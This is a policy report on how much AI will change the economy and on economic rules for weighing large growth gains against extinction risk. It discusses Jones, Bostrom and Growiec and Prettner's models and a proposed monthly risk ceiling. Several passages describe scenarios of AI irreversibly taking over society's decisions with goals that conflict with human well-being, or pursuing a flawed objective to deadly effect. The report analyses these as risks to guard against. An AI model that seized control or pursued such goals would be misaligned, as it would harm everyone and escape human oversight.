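The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mostly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance, a measure of spread, in economists' forecasts. For growth in 2030, disagreement about what happens within a given scenario accounts for 16.1 per cent of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3 per cent. Nearly all the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

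Economists still disagree about capabilities. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability below 17 per cent, and another quarter gave it at least 60. This disagreement has little influence on their growth forecasts because most of them think the scenario makes only a modest difference to growth. If two economists accept the median growth figures, but one gives the rapid scenario 7 per cent and the other gives it 20 by taking 13 points from the slow scenario, their expected growth rates differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. By contrast, among economists who were told to assume the rapid scenario, the middle half of the growth forecasts ran from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent, a gap of 1.6 points.

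Some of the apparent disagreement about effects may still be about capabilities. Each scenario combined software and robots, so two people could imagine different machines for the same scenario. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

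The finding makes arguments about timelines less useful to an assessor. Weighting the three growth figures by the economists' probabilities gives about 2.5 per cent, the same as their forecast with no scenario assumed. If new evidence changed the weights to 10 per cent slow, 60 per cent moderate and 30 per cent rapid, the result would be 2.75 per cent. Someone who expects a boom therefore has to dispute the economists' view of what capable AI does to growth, as well as their view of when it arrives.

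### How growth could become explosive

In most economic models, the number of workers limits growth. A firm that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gets less than twice the output. In models of very rapid growth, this limit disappears if AI and robots can do all the work, because the economy can then build more workers.

Suppose the machines in such an economy produce output worth half their own value each year, and their owners reinvest 20 per cent of it. Ignoring wear and tear, the stock of machines grows by 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent a year. If AI researchers then make the machines twice as productive, growth rises to 20 per cent, and the larger economy can pay for more AI research. In 2023, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this kind and found that growth could keep accelerating if AI automates both production and research. In 2021, Tom Davidson had discussed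 growth of around 30 per cent a year.

These results depend on strong assumptions. AI has to replace people in nearly every task, including physical ones, because whatever people still have to do can hold up the rest. If a product takes ten equally long steps, production becomes ten times as fast when AI makes nine of them instant, but only twice as fast when it makes five instant. AI must also add research effort at least as fast as new ideas become harder to find, and power, raw materials and regulation must not get in the way.

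Even supporters of the argument are unsure that these conditions will hold. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 per cent if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Karger and colleagues point out that Acemoglu and the growth theorists partly agree about how automation works but are describing very different AI. Acemoglu's formula suits a tool that makes a fifth of tasks somewhat cheaper. It would not suit an economy of self-building machines, which does not yet exist.

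### AI is not stalling

Of the three claims, the claim that AI progress is stalling has by far the weakest support in late 2026. The best evidence against it comes from inside a leading developer. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

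The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Outsiders can't check the whole argument because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

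But a stall would mean a figure well below 1, and METR's entire range is above that. Earlier evidence from public models is consistent with this. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. As a result, continued progress can look like a slowdown, because scores on a test that the best models have nearly mastered can rise only slightly even if the models keep improving.

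The acceleration could also reinforce itself. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence. Her extrapolation assumes that nothing runs short, including chips and power plants, which is a bold assumption. It still gives the government a reason to treat rapid progress within its ten-year period as a serious possibility.

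The 39 per cent probability that the economists gave to slow progress already looks too high, at least for software. The strongest models already finish many day-long software tasks, which is roughly what the slow scenario describes for 2030. The scenarios also cover robots, which are further behind.

### Whether AI can do whole jobs

A model can finish a day-long software task and still do poorly at an employee's job. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65 per cent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that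 led Epoch AI's own index of capabilities.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why AI's economic impact lags behind its benchmark scores. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models to do well on the test, and test designers often compare new models with older ones instead of with people. Real work also requires finding the relevant background and using unfamiliar tools.

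A model that often falls short may save little time, because somebody has to check its work. Suppose that a task takes a person four hours, that checking the AI's attempt takes one hour, and that a failed attempt is useless. The expected time is then

1 + (1 − success rate) × 4 hours

At a success rate of 25 per cent this comes to four hours, so using AI saves nothing. At 50 per cent it comes to three hours, a saving of 25 per cent, and at 80 per cent to 1.8 hours, a saving of 55 per cent. A company can therefore see its models improve for years with little benefit and then gain a great deal quickly. This is a reason to distrust forecasts that extrapolate from the small gains so far, as well as those that infer gains directly from benchmark scores.

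AI probably spreads most easily in organisations that work on it, such as Anthropic and Epoch AI. Their staff understand the models, write a lot of code and can test that code at once. Hospitals and courts have none of these advantages, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about places like them.

Revenue is a broader measure of how far AI has spread. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the spring of 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. Customers are clearly buying AI without a 40-year delay, but buying is only an early step in Narayanan and Kapoor's sequence, and factory owners bought electric motors long before they knew how to use them well.

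### Whether the economy is changing

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but the declines were no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused them. Martha Gimbel and colleagues found in 2025 that the overall mix of occupations in America was broadly stable.

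Most economists still see little evidence that AI is disrupting the job market but have begun to take the possibility seriously, according to a New York Times article by Ben Casselman quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

The data up to early 2026 fit slow spread with a large effect per user about as well as they fit a small effect, so the missing evidence does not prove that AI has little effect. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35 per cent of American work hours in 2024. If it saved 30 per cent of the time in those hours, output per hour would get a one-time rise of about 1 per cent, which is easy to miss among an economy's ordinary ups and downs. At the 24 per cent of hours that economists expect in the rapid scenario, the same saving would raise output per hour by about 7 per cent.

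A dispute over Anthropic's programmers shows that AI can be used heavily without an equally large effect on output. The company reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Programming is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that each researcher's output at least doubled. Even on these assumptions, output could have grown far less than the amount of code. Others at METR, where Thomas Kwa works, disagree with the modelling.

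An assessor who began with 70, 50 and 60 per cent for the three steps now has good reason to raise the 70 and some reason to raise the 50. The 60 should stay roughly where it was until more people use AI for more of their work.

### What each mistake costs

Whether AI's impact has been overestimated depends on which forecast is tested. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Economists expect unemployment of 6 per cent in 2030 even in the rapid scenario. If they are right, Amodei's forecast will have been much too high, but a forecast of 3.3 per cent growth could still be correct.

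A government that misjudges AI progress may build too many power plants or too few. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected AI to use 2.3 per cent of American electricity in 2030 in the slow scenario and 7.4 per cent in the rapid one. A government that builds for rapid progress and gets slow progress has spare capacity equal to about 5 per cent of the country's electricity. This wastes money, though electric cars and factories may use some of the power later. A government that makes the opposite mistake faces shortages and higher bills for years, because new plants take a long time to build.

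Overestimating and underestimating automation's effect on jobs can harm different people. If officials expect mass automation that doesn't come, they may steer students away from careers that would have suited them. If they expect little and automation comes quickly, millions of people may lose their work before any programme exists to help them. Some policies do reasonably well either way. Economists thought that offering retraining to workers displaced by automation would raise the share of adults in the workforce by 0.5 percentage points on their ordinary expectations and by 1 point in the rapid scenario, and 72 per cent supported it.

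A small economic impact is less reason to relax safeguards than it seems. Slow adoption protects hospitals and offices from hasty change, but it wouldn't stop a criminal, who needs only one copy of a dangerous model and no retrained staff. Models could become able to help with a biological attack while productivity figures still look ordinary. So the government can't lower its estimate of the risk of catastrophe just because AI may disappoint economically. Only a stall in capabilities would reduce both the economic impact and the risk of catastrophe, and a stall has less evidence behind it than the other arguments that AI's impact is overestimated.

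Requiring unneeded safeguards is also an easier mistake to correct than failing to require needed ones. If AI stalls, the government can repeal the safeguards after two years, having spent 60 billion dollars, but it can't undo a catastrophe that they might have prevented. Safeguards can also do harm, however, if they delay useful products.

### What should change the estimate

The assessor should decide in advance which observations would count as evidence, because people can interpret almost any result afterwards to fit the view they already favour. The table lists suggested observations for the next few years. The thresholds for hours, productivity and the workforce are judgements based on the American forecasts by Karger and colleagues.

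| What to watch | Evidence of a smaller impact | Evidence of a larger impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace of capability gains, including unreleased models** | It falls below its 2024–25 rate for a year, on tests that models haven't mastered | It stays at twice that rate or rises further |
| **Work graded by an employer's standard** | Scores level off below the standard | Models meet it on most tasks, in several professions |
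| **Share of work hours assisted by AI** | Below 8 per cent in 2030 | Above 13 per cent before 2030 |
| **Revenue of AI companies** | Growth slows sharply while prices hold steady | Growth continues, with more of it from outside software |
| **Growth in output per hour** | About 2 per cent a year even after AI assists a quarter of work hours | Above 3 per cent for several years |
| **Share of adults in the workforce** | It follows the trend expected from ageing | It drops below 60 per cent without a recession |
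| **Jobs at firms that adopt AI** | They change no more than at similar firms that don't | They fall, or shift to other work, soon after adoption |

Each row tests a different claim. A slowdown in capability gains would be evidence that AI progress is stalling, few AI-assisted hours would be evidence that adoption is slow, and flat productivity despite many assisted hours would be evidence that AI has little effect on productivity. If productivity is flat and few people use AI, the assessor has learned about adoption but almost nothing about AI's effect when people do use it.

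Several of these signs can be misleading. Productivity often jumps after a recession because firms have dismissed their least productive workers, and revenue can fall because competition has made AI cheaper, which would speed up its spread. Test results come out within weeks of a new model, but statisticians need years of data to detect a change in productivity growth. A government that waits for the productivity figures before preparing will know much more about AI's impact but will have used up a good part of its ten years.

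## Weighing large benefits against catastrophe

Suppose unrestricted development would probably make the people in the example far richer and healthier, but would also carry a 5 per cent chance of killing them all. Even with better estimates of the benefits and the risk, the government would need a rule for weighing one against the other to decide whether to go ahead. Safety regulators and economists tend to use very different rules.

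### Fixed limits and trade-offs

A regulator can set a fixed limit on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding. Nuclear regulators treat some accidents this way, so an operator can't make up for a dangerous design by promising cheap electricity. Economists more often trade off benefits against harms by expressing both in the same unit and accepting a risk if the benefit is larger.

Fixed limits on risk protect people who bear the risk without sharing in the benefit. They are also harder to weaken. If promised benefits could raise the limit, developers could keep promising new cures until it no longer restricted them. Fixed limits also require the regulator to estimate only the risk, which is already difficult, and not the value of medicines that haven't been invented yet.

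The main argument for trade-offs is that refusing a benefit can also kill people. If a drug kills 1 patient in 10,000 and the disease kills 1 in 100, banning the drug leads to more deaths. Setting a limit on risk also involves a trade-off, because somebody has to choose how much risk to allow. Grounding every aircraft would end plane crashes, but people accept some risk because they want to fly.

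Touzet and colleagues found both approaches in the older industries they studied. For AI, they suggest that regulators set a tolerable level of risk in advance and compare developers' estimates with it. They leave the choice of level to policymakers and democratic debate.

### A limit of 1 per cent a month

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, proposes in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that no company be allowed to create more than a 1 per cent existential risk per month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk in advance, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

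The group derives the number from an illustrative forecast. In it, developers working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outclasses top experts at virtually all mental work, and AI has a 75 per cent chance of irreversibly taking over. The group supposes that regulation could cut that chance to around 40 per cent without letting China take the lead. If three companies each run a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, their combined risk is about 42 per cent, close to the 40 per cent figure.

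The group admits that the limit is "enormously high". It notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and a plane crash is a far smaller disaster. The limit is also fixed only in form, because the group would tighten it if China regulated its own companies and relax it if China sped up. The benefit of staying ahead can therefore justify extra risk.

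To stay ahead, a regulator also has to limit delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a government can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline for development. The answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows. In a scenario that uses the AI Futures Project's figures, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. If a company used all its computing power for this research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises.

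Under Gan's main policy, the company works only on safety at first and then develops AI along its original path, some months late. Because its computing power keeps growing, it can later follow that path with a smaller share of it and use the rest for more safety research. At the lowest research productivity for which this works, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports the two figures separately, without converting one into the other. Few people would hesitate to accept that trade-off, but closer cases require some way of comparing lives with money.

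### The price of a small risk of death

Economists weigh large benefits against catastrophe using the value of a statistical life, the amount people or governments will pay to reduce the risk of death, per death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million, a typical American figure.

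In the example, required safeguards cost $30 billion a year. At $10 million per life, they are worth their cost if they prevent an average of 3,000 deaths a year.

This method works for small risks, but it doesn't imply that someone would accept certain death for $10 million, or a one-in-three chance of death for a third of that sum. For large risks, an economist needs a model of how the value of life changes as the risk grows.

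### When to switch the AI off

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that society can run for as long as it likes. While it runs, people get richer quickly, but each year brings some risk of extinction. The model uses these symbols:

- **T** is the number of years the AI runs.
- **g** is the yearly growth rate of consumption while it runs.
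- **δ** (delta) is the yearly risk of extinction while it runs.
- **c₀** is consumption per person today, and **c** is consumption per person at the end of the run.
- **u(c)** is utility, or how good a year of life is at consumption c. Death has a utility of zero.
- **u′(c)** is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption.
- **N** is the number of people.
- **ρ** (rho) is the rate at which a planner discounts future years.

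Consumption ends up at c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The survivors then consume c every year for ever. Expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ

Running the AI slightly longer has a cost, because extinction at rate δ would destroy utility of u(c). It also has a benefit, because consumption grows by g × c and each extra unit adds u′(c). N and ρ affect both equally and cancel out. The best moment to stop is when the cost has risen to match the benefit:

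δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If a 40-year-old American has another 40 years to live and the value of a statistical life is $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today.

With growth of 10 per cent and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, g/δ is 10. Running the AI for the first year gains 0.10 of a year's consumption. It also brings a 1 per cent chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, which is an expected loss of 0.06. The expected loss is smaller than the gain, so people should start. As they get richer, v rises from 6, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

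How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ (gamma), which describes how quickly extra income loses its value. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, and v equals 6 + ln(c/c₀). It reaches 10 when ln(c/c₀) is 4, after consumption has risen about 55-fold. With γ = 2, v equals 7c/c₀ − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption has risen by only 57 per cent.

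| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Final consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **γ = 1** | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| **γ = 2** | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| **γ = 3** | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g/δ is 5. Life is already worth more than that, so stopping at once is best in all three cases. With logarithmic utility, the higher risk therefore changes the best choice from 40 years of AI to none, even though no expert could reliably tell the two risks apart. Jones made up both figures for illustration.

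Under the same rule, starting the AI is worthwhile only if δ is below g/6, which is 1.7 per cent a year for growth of 10 per cent. If AI adds only 1.3 percentage points to growth, which is the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios in the economists' forecasts for 2030, the highest acceptable risk is roughly 0.2 per cent a year. Someone who thinks forecasters have overestimated AI's benefits should therefore accept less risk of extinction.

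### Why more income can't justify large risks

Utility behaves very differently at high incomes when γ is above 1. This table starts both columns at 6, to match today's value of life:

| Consumption compared with today | Utility with γ = 1 | Utility with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Same** | 6 | 6 |
| **2 times** | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| **10 times** | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| **55 times** | 10 | 6.98 |
| **Unlimited** | Unlimited | 7 |

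With γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, and an average American already has 6. Extinction would reduce it to 0. A gamble on unlimited wealth therefore breaks even at a 1 in 7 (14 per cent) risk of extinction, because a 6 in 7 chance of 7 is worth 6. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) has no upper limit, so unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and a large economic literature uses values of γ above 1.

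Even 14 per cent is too high, because the economy would also grow without AI. In a second, more detailed model, Jones has society choose between adopting AI, with a one-time risk of extinction at the start, and growing by 2 per cent a year without it. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling, so the highest acceptable risk for unlimited wealth falls to 7.1 per cent. For AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year, it is 4.9 per cent.

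*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) makes a similar change to the first model by letting the economy grow by 2 per cent a year after people switch the AI off. In one case, this cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and in another the AI is no longer worth starting.

### Why longer lives can

An AI that speeds up research might also prevent deaths. Jones considers one that halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the highest risks of extinction that a planner would accept for it:

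| What AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% growth** | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| **10% growth and doubled lifespans** | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| **Unlimited wealth** | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| **Unlimited wealth and doubled lifespans** | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Extra income makes a good year slightly better, whereas a longer life adds whole years. Jones describes lower mortality as being "in the same units" as existential risk. If the planner discounts future years by 1 per cent and the yearly chance of death is also 1 per cent, a life of steady quality is worth 1/0.02, or 50 good years. Halving the death rate to 0.5 per cent doubles the expected lifespan and raises that value to 1/0.015, or about 67 good years. A 75 per cent chance of 67 good years is worth the same as a certain 50, so doubling lifespans can justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction without any increase in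 income.

This result depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that only the dangerous AI can extend lives. Under the halt in the example, companies may still use existing models for medical research, so the dangerous AI's benefit should include only the years of life it would add beyond what those models achieve. The second is that a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases, but humanity is certain to survive only in the second. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two cases differently and that their view could lower the acceptable risk.

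### A much lower limit on acceptable risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get a far more cautious result. They start from a tree of scenarios with four probabilities:

- **p₁:** AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people.
- **p₂:** If it does, it takes over society's most important decisions.
- **p₃:** If it takes over, its goals conflict with human well-being from the start.
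- **p₄:** If its goals are good at first, it can't correct them when circumstances change.

The probability of extinction or permanent loss of human control is then

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are one half, this comes to about 19 per cent. Without such AI, growth continues much as before, and if people keep control of the AI, growth is somewhat faster. Wealth grows explosively only if AI with good, correctable goals takes over, because human decision-makers would otherwise slow the economy down. The greatest benefit therefore depends on a takeover, which is also the most dangerous step. If people could get most of the growth while staying in charge, the gamble would be much less attractive.

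They also describe how an AI meant to serve people could end up killing them. It might maximise a measure of consumption that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water, or includes something deadly, such as a new addictive drug. It might ignore the growing side effects of its success. It might also stop working after people had come to depend on machines they couldn't run themselves.

Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk a benevolent planner would accept. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, the planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, and risk aversion is 1.5. The planner would then accept at most a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction. If extinction were certain, it would have to come at least 196 years after the takeover for the planner to accept AI. If the yearly risk kept rising with consumption, the planner would never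 accept AI.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| **0.7** | Anything short of certainty |
| **1** | 45% |
| **1.5** | 0.28% |
| **2** | 0.001% |

Risk aversion explains only part of the difference from Jones. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero for a person at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, subsistence would be one dollar a year. At risk aversion of 1.5, this person already has 99.5 per cent of the highest possible utility, so AI can add almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Replacing 430 with 6, and changing nothing else, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. A government shouldn't adopt 0.28 per cent as a safety limit when it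 depends so heavily on the technical choice of where to set utility at zero.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up as much as 87.5 per cent of all consumption, every year for ever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. That is a very large share, but an economy that grows by 30 per cent a year would make up an eightfold fall in consumption in about seven years. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and cite an estimate that it spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

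That conclusion also holds with less extreme figures. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 expected lives in a world of 8 billion people. Even at $1 million per life, a tenth of the American value, that reduction is worth $8 billion. But it is difficult to show that a particular safety programme would achieve it.

### Waiting for safer AI

A planner who finds the risk too high today could wait for it to fall. Jones doesn't model this option but accepts that delay may be best while safety research is still lowering the risk. Houlden adds a six-month pause, after which AI brings 30 per cent growth and the yearly risk has fallen from 1 per cent to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. Depending on the assumptions, the pause raises welfare by as much as 3.27 per cent or lowers it by about 0.4 per cent. It helps only if extra income keeps much of its value and either the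 planner discounts the future lightly or the pause brings the larger safety gain. In the other cases, the welfare lost by delaying growth outweighs the added safety.

Waiting also costs lives if AI would have saved them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure ageing. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and would have 1,400 with it, which is how long they would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the risk that everyone dies at launch, launching immediately gives people more years on average than never launching as long as

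(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent. Neither threshold justifies launching now, because both come from comparing a launch now with never launching, and a government could instead launch later.

Bostrom's other models include that choice. In the basic version, everyone has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year before launch. Suppose that the risk of launching is 50 per cent and that another year of research would cut it by a tenth, to 45 per cent. The chance of success would rise from 50 to 55 per cent, a relative gain of 10 per cent, which easily outweighs the chance of dying during that year. Once the risk has fallen to 20 per cent, cutting it by another tenth raises the chance of success only from 80 to 82 per cent. This relative gain of 2.5 per cent is no larger than the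 chance of dying, so waiting is no longer worthwhile.

The constant death rate overstates the harm of short pauses. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population. At that rate, waiting in the same example is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 7 per cent. A delay of several decades would do more harm per year, because the people alive today would grow old.

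In many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause before full use, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause often lasts months or a few years. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest during this pause, because researchers can study the real system. If they can also test it, the best launch date depends on the results. The developers should launch soon if the system passes and wait if it keeps failing.

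Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could increase the danger. Developers might move to less careful countries or to military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent. These are good reasons to prepare a pause carefully. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies requested roughly this in a July 2026 open letter, which asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" now.

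People can support a pause and still value the benefits of AI. The AI Futures Project has proposed that America and China temporarily stop the most advanced research. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that people have to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth.

### Whether future generations count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive today. He says in an introductory note to an online version that he set aside an analysis focused on existential risk and might never finish it. Leaving out future people matters a great deal because extinction would also prevent anyone from being born later.

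Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones recalculates the results for unlimited wealth with a much lower discount rate. With γ = 2 and no change in lifespans, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every future generation would live longer too.

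That 91 per cent assumes that people can get the longer lives only by taking the risk. If a safer AI could deliver the same medicine a century later, several generations would miss out on the extra years, but later generations would lose nothing, whereas extinction would take everything from all of them. Bostrom made a similar point in 2003, showing that even very long delays can in theory be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce existential risk.

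### Who gains and who decides

People's interests also differ within the present generation. In Jones's model, with γ = 2, growth of 10 per cent and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, a person with average consumption would want to run AI for 4.5 years. Someone who consumes half the average would want to run it for more than 11 years, while someone who consumes twice the average would not want to run it at all. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, but if AI's owners keep most of the new wealth, the poor share the risk of extinction and receive little in return. Growiec and Prettner add that even AI with broadly good goals could leave many people worse off, since people disagree about how to weigh one person's welfare against another's.

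Bostrom points out that people who are old or seriously ill also have reason to prefer an early launch, because they may not live to see a later one. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore generally favour an earlier date. The statistician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

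The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A surgeon normally needs the patient's permission, but a company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse. Supporters of rapid development can reply that a ban also imposes a risk without consent, on patients who will die waiting for a cure. Both sides are right, so consent can't settle the matter unless people have some way to decide together.

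Most people currently have hardly any say in whether to develop transformative AI. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to decide, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to risk extinction or feel forced to by competition. Most people might be more cautious. They might also fear extinction more than their attitude to their own death would suggest, because someone who takes a dangerous job can expect family and friends to live on, while extinction would kill them too.

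This is a strong reason to combine the two approaches. A legislature could openly debate and set a ceiling on the risk of extinction, and officials could then weigh costs against benefits among the options below it. If the ceiling were 1 per cent over ten years, the government in the example would have to reject unrestricted development, with its 5 per cent risk, however rich it might make people. If safeguards and a halt both kept the risk under 1 per cent, the government could choose between them by comparing their costs and benefits. But if developers abroad carry on, even a halt at home might leave the risk at 2 per cent. No option would then meet the ceiling, and the government would have to compare how much each one could reduce the risk and at what cost.

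## Separating what can be controlled from what cannot

An assessment has to separate what a government can decide from what it must take as given. The government in the example can stop companies from training more capable models at home, but developers abroad may carry on. It can also require safeguards without being able to ensure that they work. Assessors often confuse what the government can control with what anyone can find out.

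### Learning and acting

Study can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) illustrate the difference with the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. Bin Laden either was or wasn't there, so the planners' uncertainty about his presence was mainly epistemic. Their uncertainty about whether the raid would succeed was mainly aleatory.

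The boundary between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty depends partly on the analyst. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory if not. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise treats the distinction as a decision about where to stop refining a model. The two kinds also tend to occur together. In an example from *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, the wind on a building is random, but engineers estimate its probabilities from past records, so more records improve their estimates.

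An uncertainty is controllable if the decision-maker's choices can change the thing in question, and uncontrollable if the decision-maker must take it as given. This is separate from whether the outcome can be predicted. A weather service can predict a storm but can't stop it. A driver can't know whether a tyre will burst, but can make it less likely by replacing the tyre.

The table gives an example of each combination for a large AI developer.

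| | The developer can change it | The developer must take it as given |
|---|---|---|
| **Study can reduce the uncertainty** | Whether its test environment is cut off from the internet | How capable a rival's unreleased model already is |
| **Chance remains** | How many dangerous requests get past its filter this year | Whether an earthquake shuts a chip factory next year |

Engineers can check the test environment's connection and close it. The company may learn about the rival's model from leaks, or at the latest when the rival releases it, but knowing about the model won't let the company reduce its capabilities.

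The company can control how often dangerous requests get past the filter without being able to predict which ones will. Suppose people make 100,000 dangerous requests a year and 1 in 10,000 gets through at random, an average of ten a year. If the company adds an independent check that stops nine out of ten of those, the average falls to one.

A government can reduce a risk even when it can't prevent the hazard. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) divides a risk into the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. Nobody can prevent a volcanic eruption, but a government can refuse building permits near the volcano and plan evacuations. With a technology, a government can sometimes remove the hazard too, as several countries did by banning asbestos. If a government can't stop foreign criminals from using AI to attack hospitals, it can still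 require hospitals to keep vital machines off the internet and store backups.

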